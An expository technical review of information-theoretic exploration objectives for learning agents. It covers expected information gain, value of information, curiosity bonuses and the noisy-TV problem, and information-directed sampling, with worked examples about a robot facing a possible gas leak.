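# Information-theoretic objectives for exploration and active perception in safe learning agents

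## What does it mean for an agent to seek information?

A learning agent is a program or machine that chooses actions, receives observations in return and uses them to adjust its later choices. It has to explore because it does not initially know what many of its actions do. In information-theoretic exploration, the agent estimates before acting how much information each available action would provide, in the units established by Claude Shannon's theory of communication in the 1940s, and favours the actions with the highest estimates. Statisticians use the same calculation to plan experiments, and roboticists use it in active perception, the study of machines that decide where to look.

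The calculation does not account for harm. This matters little in a computer game that restarts after every failure, but while learning what their actions do, a physical robot can break and an industrial or medical system can injure people. Researchers in safe exploration try to design agents that learn what they need to know without causing such harm.

Suppose a robot is in front of a closed door, and the room behind it may contain a gas leak that the robot's motors would ignite. The robot can go in, take a long detour, or first stop to take a reading from a gas sensor. The sensor is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a leak. Information theory deals only with how far the reading would shift the robot's beliefs, but the value of stopping for it also depends on whether that shift would change the robot's choice.

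### Measuring what a reading teaches

Suppose the robot starts with a prior probability of 50% that there is a leak. Out of 100 such doors, 50 would hide a leak. The sensor would sound its alarm at 40 of those and, wrongly, at 10 of the 50 safe doors. Since 40 of the 50 alarms are genuine, the robot should raise the probability of a leak to 80% after an alarm. By the same reasoning, it should lower the probability to 20% after silence. The revised probability is called the posterior, and the procedure is called Bayesian updating.

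Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, in this case leak and no leak. Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, while natural logarithms give it in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). When the robot's probability of a leak is 50%, its entropy is 1 bit. At 80% or 20% it is 0.72 bits, at 10% it is 0.47, and at certainty it is zero.

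The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two sets of probabilities, q and p, over the same states:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log₂( q(x) / p(x) )

It is zero only when q and p are the same. When q is the posterior and p is the prior, it is called the information gain, and it measures how much an observation changed the robot's beliefs. An alarm that raises the robot's belief from 50% to 80% yields 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. Silence yields the same amount because it lowers the belief from 50% to 20%.

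The robot has to decide whether to take the reading before it knows the result, so it needs an average over the possible results, each weighted by its current probability. That average is the expected information gain. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of how statisticians choose experiments, give several equivalent forms of it. Two of them matter most:

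EIG(a) = E[ KL( p(θ | y, a) ‖ p(θ) ) ]

EIG(a) = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | y, a) ]

Here θ is the unknown (leak or no leak), a is the action, y is the observation that follows, and E is the average over y. The top line is the average change in belief. The bottom line is entropy before the observation minus average entropy after it. For the door at 50%, the bottom line gives 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, as before.

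If the prior is 10% instead, the sensor sounds at 26% of such doors. Most of those alarms are false, so an alarm raises the probability of a leak only to 31%, while silence lowers it to just under 3%. The expected information gain is about 0.10 bits, little more than a third of the earlier figure. The sensor is the same, but the robot has less to learn because it is already fairly sure there is no leak.

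The 10% case also shows that the two formulas agree only on average. An alarm there makes the robot *more* uncertain, raising the entropy of its beliefs from 0.47 to 0.89 bits. The gain from that alarm is minus 0.42 bits when measured as a fall in entropy, but plus 0.24 bits when measured by KL divergence, because the robot's beliefs changed considerably. The KL form can never be negative, which is one reason to prefer it when describing what an agent learned from a single observation. Rainforth and colleagues instead define the gain from a single outcome as a fall in entropy, so the term's meaning varies between papers.

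Expected information gain equals the mutual information between the observation and the unknown, which measures how much knowing either one would reduce uncertainty about the other. Because mutual information is symmetrical, the robot can also calculate it by taking the entropy of the reading and subtracting the entropy the reading would still have if the robot knew whether there was a leak. When the chance of a leak is 10%, this is 0.83 − 0.72, which gives the same 0.10 bits if the subtraction is done before rounding. This method is often easier because the robot has to predict sensor readings but doesn't have to compute a posterior.

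With one door and one sensor, the calculation can be done by hand. With camera images or continuous measurements it becomes hard, because every simulated observation needs its own average over the hypotheses. The basic remedy is to sample both the observations and the hypotheses. With N simulated observations and M hypotheses for each, the mean squared error of the estimate shrinks roughly as a/N + b/M², where a and b are constants of the problem. Rainforth and colleagues regard this computational burden as arguably the main reason why the method spread slowly, especially where an agent must decide quickly.

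### Uncertainty that no data will remove

Suppose a screen on the wall next to the door shows the result of a new fair coin flip every second. The robot cannot predict the flips, so each result has 1 bit of entropy, more than the gas sensor's reading has at a prior of 10%. But the flips have no connection with the room, so looking at the screen does not change the robot's probability of a leak, and the information gain about the leak is zero. A rule that rewarded unpredictable observations would rank the screen above the sensor.

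Randomness of the screen's kind is aleatoric uncertainty, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) describes as the irreducible part, the part a learner cannot get rid of. Uncertainty that more data would remove is epistemic. Mutual information offers a way to separate them, because the entropy of any observation splits exactly into two terms:

H(y) = H(y | θ) + I(y; θ)

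H(y | θ) is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew θ, and researchers commonly interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. The rest is the mutual information I(y; θ), which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty. At a prior of 50%, the sensor's 1 bit of entropy splits into 0.72 bits of sensor noise and 0.28 bits about the leak, while the screen's 1 bit is all noise. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) treats the split as crucial for decisions because gathering more data makes sense only for reducing epistemic uncertainty.

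The split depends on which unknown θ stands for, and whoever builds the agent has to choose that unknown. If the robot did not know the bias of the screen's coin and thought every bias equally likely, the first toss would carry about 0.28 bits about the bias, but still nothing about the leak. To two decimal places, that is as much information as the sensor's reading carries about the leak.

For neural networks, the usual estimate comes from an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. The estimate is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). If one network puts the probability of a leak at 90% and another puts it at 10%, the average prediction is 50%, which has 1 bit of entropy, while each network's own prediction has 0.47 bits. The difference of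 0.53 bits comes from their disagreement. If both networks predicted 50%, the difference would be zero.

This works only to the extent that disagreement tracks ignorance, which recent results give reason to doubt. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), mutual information does not always reach its maximum when the learner knows nothing, as a measure of ignorance should, and existing estimators do little better than chance once there is appreciable aleatoric noise. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses a different fault, which Fellaji and Pennerath named the "epistemic uncertainty hole", in which the estimate of epistemic uncertainty can shrink as networks get larger, even when they have had little training data. An exploring agent with that fault would treat a situation it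 had hardly met as familiar. The equation for the split is exact, but it is doubtful whether its two terms, and the estimates of them, really measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

### What a reading is worth

Bits measure how much a belief changes, even though the change may not affect what the robot does. The value of information measures only how much an observation improves the decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) defines it as the best expected payoff from choosing after seeing the observation, minus the best expected payoff from choosing without it. If two states are equally likely, and the payoff is 1 for the action that fits the state and 0 otherwise, a sensor that is right with probability q has a value of q − 1/2. The robot's reading at a 50% prior therefore has a value of 0.30.

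If the prior probability of a leak is 10% and the payoffs are the same, the sensor reading provides 0.10 bits of information but has no value for the decision. An alarm raises the probability of a leak to 31%, still below 50%, so the robot should go in whether or not the alarm sounds.

Equal payoffs are unrealistic for a gas leak. Suppose instead that a needless detour has a loss of 1 and entering a room with a leak has a loss of 10. The robot should then take the detour whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. At a prior of 50%, a silent sensor still leaves a 20% chance of a leak, so the robot should take the detour whatever the reading, and the reading has no value. At a prior of 10%, the robot should take the detour if the sensor sounds and enter if it is silent, and the reading reduces the expected loss from 0.90 to 0.38.

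| Prior probability of a leak | Information in one reading | Value if either mistake costs 1 | Value if entering a leak costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 bits | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 bits | 0 | 0.52 |

The number of bits is the same across each row, but the value changes with the stakes. When the stakes are unequal, only the reading with less information is worth taking.

Tuisov (2026) proved in *Search as Computation Allocation* that the most informative query can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one. The proof uses two unknown bits, one fair and one biased, and a decision-maker who must guess both but can look up only one. Suppose the biased bit is 1 only 10% of the time, and the penalty for guessing the fair bit wrong is a hundredth of the penalty for guessing the biased bit wrong. Looking up the fair bit then yields 1 bit of information, compared with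 0.47 for the biased bit, but has only a twentieth of the value. Reducing the penalty for the fair bit further brings the ratio of the two values as close to zero as one likes.

Tuisov also proved an upper limit on the value of an observation. When the largest possible loss is L and the loss depends only on the unknown that the information concerns, the value is at most L × √(I/2), where I is the information in nats. For the reading at a 50% prior and equal costs, the limit is 0.31 and the actual value is 0.30. An agent can therefore safely ignore an observation with almost no information about the relevant unknown, as long as the possible loss is not enormous. This condition matters for safety because the limit rises in proportion to L. In one kind of task, the value of an observation exactly equals its expected information gain. The agent's final job in such a task is to state probabilities,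 and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

Designers often measure information in bits rather than by its value for a decision, and a second reading at the door shows why. Take the 50% prior and equal costs again, and suppose the robot has already heard one alarm. A second alarm would confirm its choice, and silence would bring it back to 50%, where neither choice is better, so it gains nothing from the second reading in either case. Liang sets students the same problem as an exercise, with a signal that is right 75% of the time. With three readings, however, the robot can go by the majority, which is right 89.6% of the time instead of 80%. The second reading is therefore worth taking only if a third can follow. A rule that looks one observation ahead would stop too early, and Tuisov notes the same failure in algorithms that search trees of possible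 moves. Looking further ahead avoids it, but the exact calculation has to cover every later choice and soon becomes unmanageable. Measuring in bits avoids the problem because the second reading is expected to add 0.18 bits even if no third follows. With consistent updating, the expected gains from successive readings add up to the expected gain from the whole series. Bits are a cruder measure, but the designer can use them without knowing in advance which decisions the knowledge will serve.

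### From experiments to robots

Statisticians were already working with both ideas in the 1950s. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the value of information to David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how far they reduced expected loss, with later contributions from Morris DeGroot and Ronald Howard. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), Dennis Lindley adapted Shannon's measure to experiments by adding a prior over the quantity under study. The result is the expected information gain of the door example. Lindley applied it to cases in which the aim was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

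David MacKay's 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* brought the measure to machine learning, where the "experiment" is the choice of the next data point. The paper derived three selection criteria, which differ in what the learner should gain information about. All three assume that the truth lies among the hypotheses the learner is considering, and MacKay thought this might prove to be their main weakness. In the door example, suppose the gas sensor is broken and sounds at random, but the robot has no hypothesis under which it could be broken. The robot will still calculate an expected gain of 0.28 bits, and after an alarm it will still raise the probability of a leak to 80%, even though the alarm carries no information about a leak. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* separates uncertainty about which hypothesis in a given set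 is best from uncertainty about whether the set is the right one. Expected information gain measures only the first kind.

*Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design* (Cohn, 1994) built on MacKay's results and on earlier work by the statistician Valerii Fedorov. Cohn asked how to act "when the only goal is to learn as much as possible", and used the answer to let a neural network choose its own queries and actions. The network learned to generalise well by exploring its domain "efficiently and completely", though this required a lot of computation. Complete exploration is harmless in a simulation, but it may not be in the physical world.

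Roboticists came to the subject through hardware. In *Revisiting Active Perception*, Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016) begin their history with Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972 and that could plan the use of its own sensors. Martin Tenenbaum, a member of the same team, wrote his 1970 dissertation on a vision system that adjusted its own camera. In 1971, Harry Barrow and Robin Popplestone suggested that a machine unsure of an object might walk round it or prod it. Bajcsy (1988) set out the field's programme in *Active Perception*, objecting that "we do not just see, we look" at a time when most machine perception consisted of analysing pictures that someone else had taken.

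The 2016 history defines an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wishes to sense, and then chooses what to perceive and how, when and where to do so. It emphasises the *why*, using the example of a program that recognises knives in images with 90% success. That may be good enough for searching a photograph collection, but a kitchen robot acting on the program's answers would pick up the wrong object one time in ten. The robot should treat each answer as a suggestion and move to get a better view. None of this requires information theory, and much early work did not use it. But by around 2000 some computer vision researchers were using ideas similar to Lindley's, and Paninski, surveying such uses across statistics, vision and machine learning, found a "wide and somewhat scattered literature".

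### When observing is also acting

The robot at the door makes one decision, but an agent that acts for days or years needs a model of how its actions affect its later situation. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state of the world and the next reward depend only on the current state and action. The reward is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is. Often the agent cannot see the state directly and must infer it, as the robot uses its sensor to infer whether there is a leak. The model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the agent's probabilities over the hidden states are called its belief.

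A policy is a rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. Some regret is unavoidable because learning takes time. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) treat information only as a means to reward, so an agent has to weigh the reward it gives up to acquire particular bits against the reward they will bring.

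Whether the agent can make up its losses depends on the environment. In an ergodic environment, it can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost, as when a robot is destroyed in an explosion. Theorists have proved that traps are an obstacle to some of the strongest guarantees they would like to give for learning agents. A safety constraint is a limit on harm that must hold both during and after learning. For instance, a designer might require that the chance of igniting gas stay below one in a million over the whole training period.

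The robot at the door could also find out for certain whether there is a leak by going in. At a prior of 50%, entering would yield the full 1 bit, compared with 0.28 bits from the sensor. At a prior of 10%, it would yield 0.47 bits, compared with 0.10. A robot that ranked its actions by expected information gain alone would therefore enter the room every time.

The theory of the value of information, as it stands, does not rule this out. Tuisov proved that an observation can never have negative expected value, before counting the resources spent to obtain it, because the agent can ignore it. But that framework explicitly excludes intermediate steps that change the outside world, such as entering the room. If entering causes an explosion, the robot cannot avoid the damage by ignoring what it saw.

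The expected information gain of an action cannot exceed the entropy of the observation it leads to, so the agent learns almost nothing from an action whose results it can already predict. An action scores highly only if the agent cannot predict its results, which also gives the agent little reason to consider it safe. Many such actions are harmless, and some dangers are familiar enough that the agent can avoid them without further study. Still, the actions an agent understands least are often both the most informative and the most dangerous, and the formula for expected information gain does not distinguish harmless unknowns from fatal ones.

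## Which measure of information should an agent maximise?

Designers often make an agent explore by giving it an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent calculates for itself and adds to the task's reward. Expected information gain is one candidate for this bonus, and there are at least four others, some much easier to compute. Several of these measures would send an agent to much the same places in a world without randomness, but they lead to very different behaviour when the world is noisy.

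### Five candidates

An agent in state s takes an action a, which leads to an observation y. The agent predicts y with probabilities p(y | s, a), which average over all the values it considers possible for θ, the unknown parameters of its world model.

The simplest bonus is surprise, or its close relative, prediction error:

surprise = −log p(y | s, a)

prediction error = ‖y − f(s, a)‖²

Here f(s, a) is a single best guess at y. If the agent's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centred on that guess, the two quantities differ only by a scale and a constant. Both have to wait for the observation. To compare actions in advance, the agent can use the surprise it expects on average, which is the entropy of the observation:

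expected surprise = H(y | s, a)

Expected information gain subtracts the entropy that would remain if the agent knew θ:

EIG(s, a) = H(y | s, a) − E[ H(y | s, a, θ) ]

State entropy is a property of a whole policy. If d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, then

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

The entropy of the agent's state visits is highest when the agent divides its time evenly among all the states, which for 100 states gives 6.6 bits. It requires no model of how the world works, and because it depends only on where the agent goes, researchers can combine it with limits on where the agent may go. But it does not fall as the agent learns, so an agent maximising it would have to keep visiting every state even after it understood them all perfectly.

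The fifth candidate, empowerment, measures control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005:

E(s) = max I(a; y | s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. This is the Shannon capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later observations, and y can be one or many steps ahead. On an open square of a grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach five squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and empowerment drops to 1.6 bits. In a trap where no action has any effect, it is zero, so an agent maximising empowerment would avoid the traps it knew about. But the calculation takes the agent's model as given, and an agent with many options and nothing left to learn would score well.

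### What noise does to each

Suppose the true probabilities of the observations are q and the agent's predictions are p. Its average surprise is then

H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Learning can bring the KL term, which is the agent's own error, to zero, but it doesn't change H(q), the randomness of the world. Once an agent has learned everything, all further reward for surprise comes from randomness, so the agent earns the most by going to the noisiest place it can reach. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that finds a television showing static and never leaves. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control.

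The entropy of the agent's own predictions splits in the same way, into aleatoric entropy and expected information gain. In the earlier example of a coin of unknown bias, the first toss carried 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the next toss still has 1 bit of entropy, but only about 0.007 bits of that is information about the bias. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore has as much reason to watch the 101st toss as the first, while an agent rewarded for information gain soon has almost no reason to keep watching.

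State entropy has the same weakness as surprise whenever the designer's definition of the state includes the noise. In a building with 100 positions, one of which faces a screen showing ten random bits, that position contributes 1,024 distinct states and the other 99 contribute one each. An agent maximising state entropy would spend 91% of its time in front of the screen. The designer can prevent this by counting only positions, but has to know beforehand which variables are noise. An agent maximising empowerment gains nothing from the screen, because no action affects what it shows.

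Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a bonus for information gain converges to zero as data accumulate, so the agent's incentives return to those of its original task. The proof requires a prior that gives some weight to the truth. The bonus can shrink slowly. For a suitable Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction and an error bar at every point), the guaranteed rate is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d the number of inputs and α the smoothness of the function. At this rate, reducing the bonus to a tenth takes a thousand times as much data when d and α are equal.

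Caron and colleagues also tracked three bonuses in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added noise to the car's motion, either equally everywhere or more strongly at high speed and near the valley floor. In both versions, expected information gain fell towards zero as the model learned, while prediction error and entropy levelled off at higher values. An agent that used its model to plan for information gain solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with uneven noise and 17 of 20 with even noise. When it planned for entropy instead, it solved the task in 8 runs with uneven noise and 10 with even noise. Planning also mattered, because with even noise an agent that received the information-gain bonus only after acting, and did not plan with its model, did no better than one that acted at random.

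### The agents beside the noisy tile

The starkest demonstration comes from AIXIjs, a program that runs small versions of idealised Bayesian agents in a web browser. Each agent keeps a list of possible environments ν with a weight w for each, and predicts the next percept e by mixing them:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define three utilities for agents of this kind, all due to Laurent Orseau and co-workers:

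Square: u(e) = −ξ(e)

Shannon: u(e) = −log ξ(e)

KL: u(e) = entropy of w before e, minus entropy of w after e

The Square and Shannon agents seek percepts they considered improbable, whereas the KL agent seeks percepts that make it more certain which environment it is in. The KL agent's utility is a fall in entropy, which matches the KL divergence only on average. If every environment on the list is deterministic, each ν(e) is either 0 or 1, so a percept can be improbable only because the agent was unsure which environment it was in, and the Square and Shannon agents seek knowledge too. If environments can be random, ξ(e) can also be low because of noise, and neither utility distinguishes noise from the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

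*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the thesis behind the program, tested this in a gridworld, a maze of square tiles, with a noisy tile next to the agent's starting position. The tile emitted one of N percepts at random. Each time they observed it, the Shannon agent earned a reward of log N and the Square agent earned −1/N, just short of its maximum of zero. Aslanides made N large enough that both agents expected less reward from anything else in the maze. The standard settings were a 10 × 10 maze, 200 steps and 50 runs for each agent, with agents planning six steps ahead. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the tile. The KL agent explored normally, because watching the tile would not have changed its weights.

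Aslanides built that tile to be as attractive as possible, so the experiment proves that the failure can happen but gives little indication of how often it would. A second experiment used a milder source of noise, a dispenser somewhere in the maze that paid out 75% of the time. Aslanides measured what percentage of the reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps. In one version the agent knew the maze and was unsure only where the dispenser was, while in the other it learned about every tile separately.

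| Agent | Unsure only of the dispenser's location | Learning about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The ± figures are one standard deviation. In the left-hand column, the agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser. The Square and Shannon agents then stayed on the dispenser, the last remaining source of noise. The KL agent had no reason to prefer any action and wandered at random, which is at least partly why it covered more ground. The right-hand column is better evidence for information gain, with two qualifications. The Shannon utility has no upper limit, which interfered with the planning algorithm, so the Square agent is the fairer comparison. And exact entropy over all the tiles took too much computation, so the KL agent maximised a substitute built from each tile's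 estimated chance of holding the dispenser.

Noise is not always a distraction. The only noisy tile in this maze was also the only one that gave reward, and the Square and Shannon agents collected more reward than a Bayesian agent that was trying to maximise it. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeking agent did so badly.

### Estimating information gain

An agent can exactly update its beliefs over a short list of mazes, but not over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, studied Shannon and KL agents that consider all computable environments and have a finite lifetime. They proved that an ordinary program can approach a policy within any chosen margin of the best, but that one can never tell whether the program has run for long enough. Practical agents rely on cruder approximations.

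A Gaussian process gives the neatest formula. Let σₙ²(s, a) be the variance that expresses the agent's uncertainty about the underlying function after n observations, and let σ² be the variance of the noise. The next observation then has variance σₙ² + σ². Since the entropy of a bell curve is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves

I = ½ log( 1 + σₙ²(s, a) / σ² )

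*MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) sums one such term for every quantity the model predicts. It leaves out the ½, but this omission changes only the size of the bonus, not the ranking of actions. If the model's uncertainty is not Gaussian, the sum is an upper bound on the information gain.

Dividing by the noise variance σ² keeps the agent away from noisy places. If σₙ² is 1, an observation carries 0.5 bits when σ² is 1, but only 0.007 bits when σ² is 100. This works only if the agent knows how noisy each place is. If it assumes a noise variance of 1 everywhere, it will credit the noisy place with 0.5 bits, about 70 times the correct amount.

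A poorly fitting model causes the opposite error. When the designer has fixed the assumed smoothness and noise level, σₙ² depends only on where the agent has taken measurements, not on the values it measured. If the designer assumes a smooth function but the real one has a cliff between two measured points, the error bar at the cliff will still be small, and the agent will have little reason to measure there.

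For images and complicated robots, designers usually turn to ensembles of neural networks. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) proposed training several networks to predict the next state and rewarding the agent with the variance of their predictions:

r(s, a) = Var[ f₁(s, a), …, f_k(s, a) ]

The networks' predictions differ in places the agent has never visited. In a noisy place it has visited often, they should all converge on the same average outcome, so their disagreement disappears even though prediction error stays high. For this reason, *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that explore without a task, described disagreement as "not being susceptible to the noisy TV problem", provided the agent has explored the place thoroughly.

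The proviso matters because an agent rewarded for raw variance would keep returning to a noisier place long after it had become as uninformative as a quieter one. After n visits to a place with noise variance σ², an estimate of the average outcome has a variance of roughly σ²/n. After ten visits, disagreement is therefore about 0.1 where the noise variance is 1 and about 10 where it is 100, yet one more visit to either place would provide the same 0.07 bits of information. Networks that also predict how noisy each outcome will be avoid this problem in principle, because the agent can then subtract the average entropy of their predictions, as Caron and colleagues did in Mountain Car.

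Even without noise, raw disagreement overcounts information because it scores each step of a plan separately. A route that passes through the same uncertain corridor ten times gets full credit each time. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the part of each step's disagreement that earlier steps already account for, adds a term for noise and takes the logarithm. In one maze task, its agent succeeded about ten times as often as one that used the same ensemble without the correction.

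### How well the estimates hold up

Joseph and colleagues also added noise that the agent's own actions could trigger. In three maze tasks with this noise, both ensemble agents kept succeeding throughout training, while the other methods' successes fell to near zero. These included APT, which rewards an approximation of state entropy. Without noise, APT had been the strongest method in one of the mazes, with roughly twice as many successes as the corrected ensemble.

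Hou and colleagues found disagreement less robust. They divided the positions and speeds in Mountain Car into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. They also added an action that froze the car and returned random numbers in place of the true observation. The agent rewarded for disagreement visited 91% of the cells without this action and 61% with it. An agent rewarded for prediction error in features chosen to reflect what its actions control fell from 91% to 13%. Part of each drop may have little to do with curiosity, since any agent that tries the extra action spends time standing still. Even so, noise seems to affect the agent rewarded for disagreement much less than the one rewarded for prediction error.

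Hou and colleagues' own bonus is learning progress, the amount by which the model's error has recently fallen:

r = (expected log error before the last update) − (log error now)

The agent gets no bonus for watching static because its prediction error there never improves. Adding noise reduced coverage with this bonus only from 77% to 67%, although disagreement achieved much higher coverage than 77% without noise. Hou and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and zero when the gain is zero. Because this is only a lower bound, the bonus can still be large when the gain is small.

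Ensemble disagreement can also fail to detect something the ensemble should learn. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested three networks that predicted what would happen as a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block. A separate, fixed vision network extracted their input features from camera images. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position nearly tripled, but disagreement fell by about a quarter. A change in lighting that did not affect the physics raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. The networks used the block's position but not its previous motion, so all three kept making predictions that suited an ordinary floor.

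An agent exploring for disagreement would thus have had less reason to study the slippery floor than the familiar one. Plain prediction error, measured after each step, roughly doubled, so the measure most easily distorted by noise was the one that detected the change. Khan and Šiljak did not test random noise. They used only three networks and trained them briefly, but a fully trained model of the same design also failed to account for the block's motion. They think a more varied ensemble would probably not help, because networks that do not represent a change will not disagree about it.

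### Information about what?

However accurately an agent estimates information gain, it needs a target, which is the unknown it is to learn about. For a target T that depends on θ, the agent maximises I(y; T | s, a). T can be all of θ, the best action, or the answer to a question about safety. An observation can never give more information about T than about θ, but the best observation for one target may be useless for another.

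Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a building. One of two corridors is blocked, and it is equally likely to be either. A third route crosses a footbridge that has a 50% chance of bearing the robot's weight, but the bridge is so long that the open corridor is always better. The building also has a storeroom, irrelevant to the delivery, whose shelves are in one of eight equally likely arrangements. The robot has time for one risk-free check, which can establish which corridor is blocked, whether the bridge would hold, or how the shelves are arranged. The table gives the expected information gain from each check in bits.

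| Check | About the whole model | About the best route | About the bridge's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look into the storeroom | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Look down the corridors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Read a strain gauge on the bridge | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the robot seeks information about the whole model, it looks into the storeroom. Information gain gives it no reason to watch static, but still rewards it for learning irrelevant facts. If someone rearranged the shelves every night, the robot could gain 3 new bits every morning. If it seeks information about the best route, it looks down the corridors and can then deliver the parcel, but it still does not know whether the bridge is safe, which would matter if both corridors were closed one day. If it seeks information about safety, it reads the gauge but has to guess which corridor is open.

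Different targets can also lead to the same choice. If the bridge were the shortest route, its safety would help determine the best route. The gauge would then provide 1 bit about the best route and the corridors only half a bit, so a robot with either of those two targets would read the gauge.

Driving onto the bridge would reveal whether it is safe as reliably as reading the gauge, and would also score 1 bit. Making safety the target specifies what the robot should find out, but doesn't limit how it finds out.

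Most of the bonuses above target the whole model, so the designer does not have to specify a task or a hazard first. This choice still gives some kinds of information more weight than others. Sukhija and colleagues' model predicts each component of the next state and also the reward, with one term in the sum for each. For a robot with 30 state variables, 30 of the 31 terms concern how the robot and its surroundings move, and one concerns the reward. A hazard that shows up in only one of those variables also gets only one term, however serious the harm would be. An agent that seeks information about the best action can leave much of the model unlearned, but it needs a reward function to define which actions are good.

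## How much reward is information worth?

Even an agent that seeks only information about the best action has to decide how much reward to give up to get it. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, where the agent chooses repeatedly from the same few actions, or arms, and each choice earns a random reward whose average it doesn't know. If the agent always takes the arm that looks best, it may never discover a better one, but it loses reward whenever it tries a poor arm.

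### Regret per bit

Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed that the agent weigh two quantities before each choice. One is Δ, the expected regret of the coming round, measured against the best arm. The other is g, the expected information gain about which arm is best. Their information ratio is

Ψ = Δ² / g

In every round, information-directed sampling (IDS) minimizes the ratio of squared expected regret to expected information gain. Because the regret is squared, doubling it is worthwhile only if it brings at least four times the information.

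Suppose the agent knows that one arm pays out half the time. A second arm pays out 75% of the time with probability 20%, and otherwise 25% of the time. The familiar arm has an expected regret of 0.05 and teaches nothing. The other has an expected regret of 0.20 and yields 0.12 bits. If the agent tries the unfamiliar arm with probability q, the ratio is

Ψ = (0.05 + 0.15q)² / 0.12q

This is smallest when q is 1/3, so IDS starts by trying the unfamiliar arm a third of the time. Russo and Van Roy proved that IDS never has to mix more than two actions, however many are available.

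An agent that valued only the effect of its next observation on its next decision would never try the unfamiliar arm. A single success would raise that arm's expected payout from 35% to 46%, still below 50%, so the observation would have no value by itself. The agent would stay with the familiar arm and lose an average of 0.05 a round forever. Knowledge-gradient methods, which value information this way, fail for the same reason as the robot that did not take a second gas reading because it did not plan for a third.

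### A limit on total regret

If the information ratio never exceeds some number λ, total regret over T rounds has an upper limit. The proof starts from the definition of the ratio, which gives, for each round t,

Δₜ = √Ψₜ × √gₜ ≤ √λ × √gₜ

Total regret is therefore at most √λ times the sum of the √gₜ. For a fixed total of information, a sum of square roots is largest when all its terms are equal, so

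Σ √gₜ ≤ √( T × Σ gₜ )

Finally, each gₜ is an expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the best arm, A*. Those beliefs start with entropy H(A*) and their entropy cannot fall below zero, so on average the gains add up to no more than H(A*). Together these steps give

expected regret ≤ √( λ × H(A*) × T )

The agent can lose a lot of reward in a round only if it expects to learn a lot in that round, and the total amount it can learn is limited.

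When all rewards lie in a range of width 1 and information is in nats, λ can be half the number of arms. For ten arms that pay 1 or 0, with every payout rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, λ is 5 and H(A*) is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The limit over 1,000 rounds is then √(5 × 2.30 × 1,000), or about 107. Choosing arms at random would lose about 409.

Russo and Van Roy simulated this bandit and another with normally distributed rewards. For the second, they used an approximation to IDS that needs less computation. They compared IDS with two popular approaches. Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. Optimistic methods, such as Bayes UCB, pick the arm with the highest average reward that is still plausible given the data. The table gives the average regret and the regret that the worst 5% of runs exceeded.

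| Method | 0-or-1 rewards: average | Worst 5% | Bell-curve rewards: average | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 158.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 53.9 | 69.1 | 126.5 |
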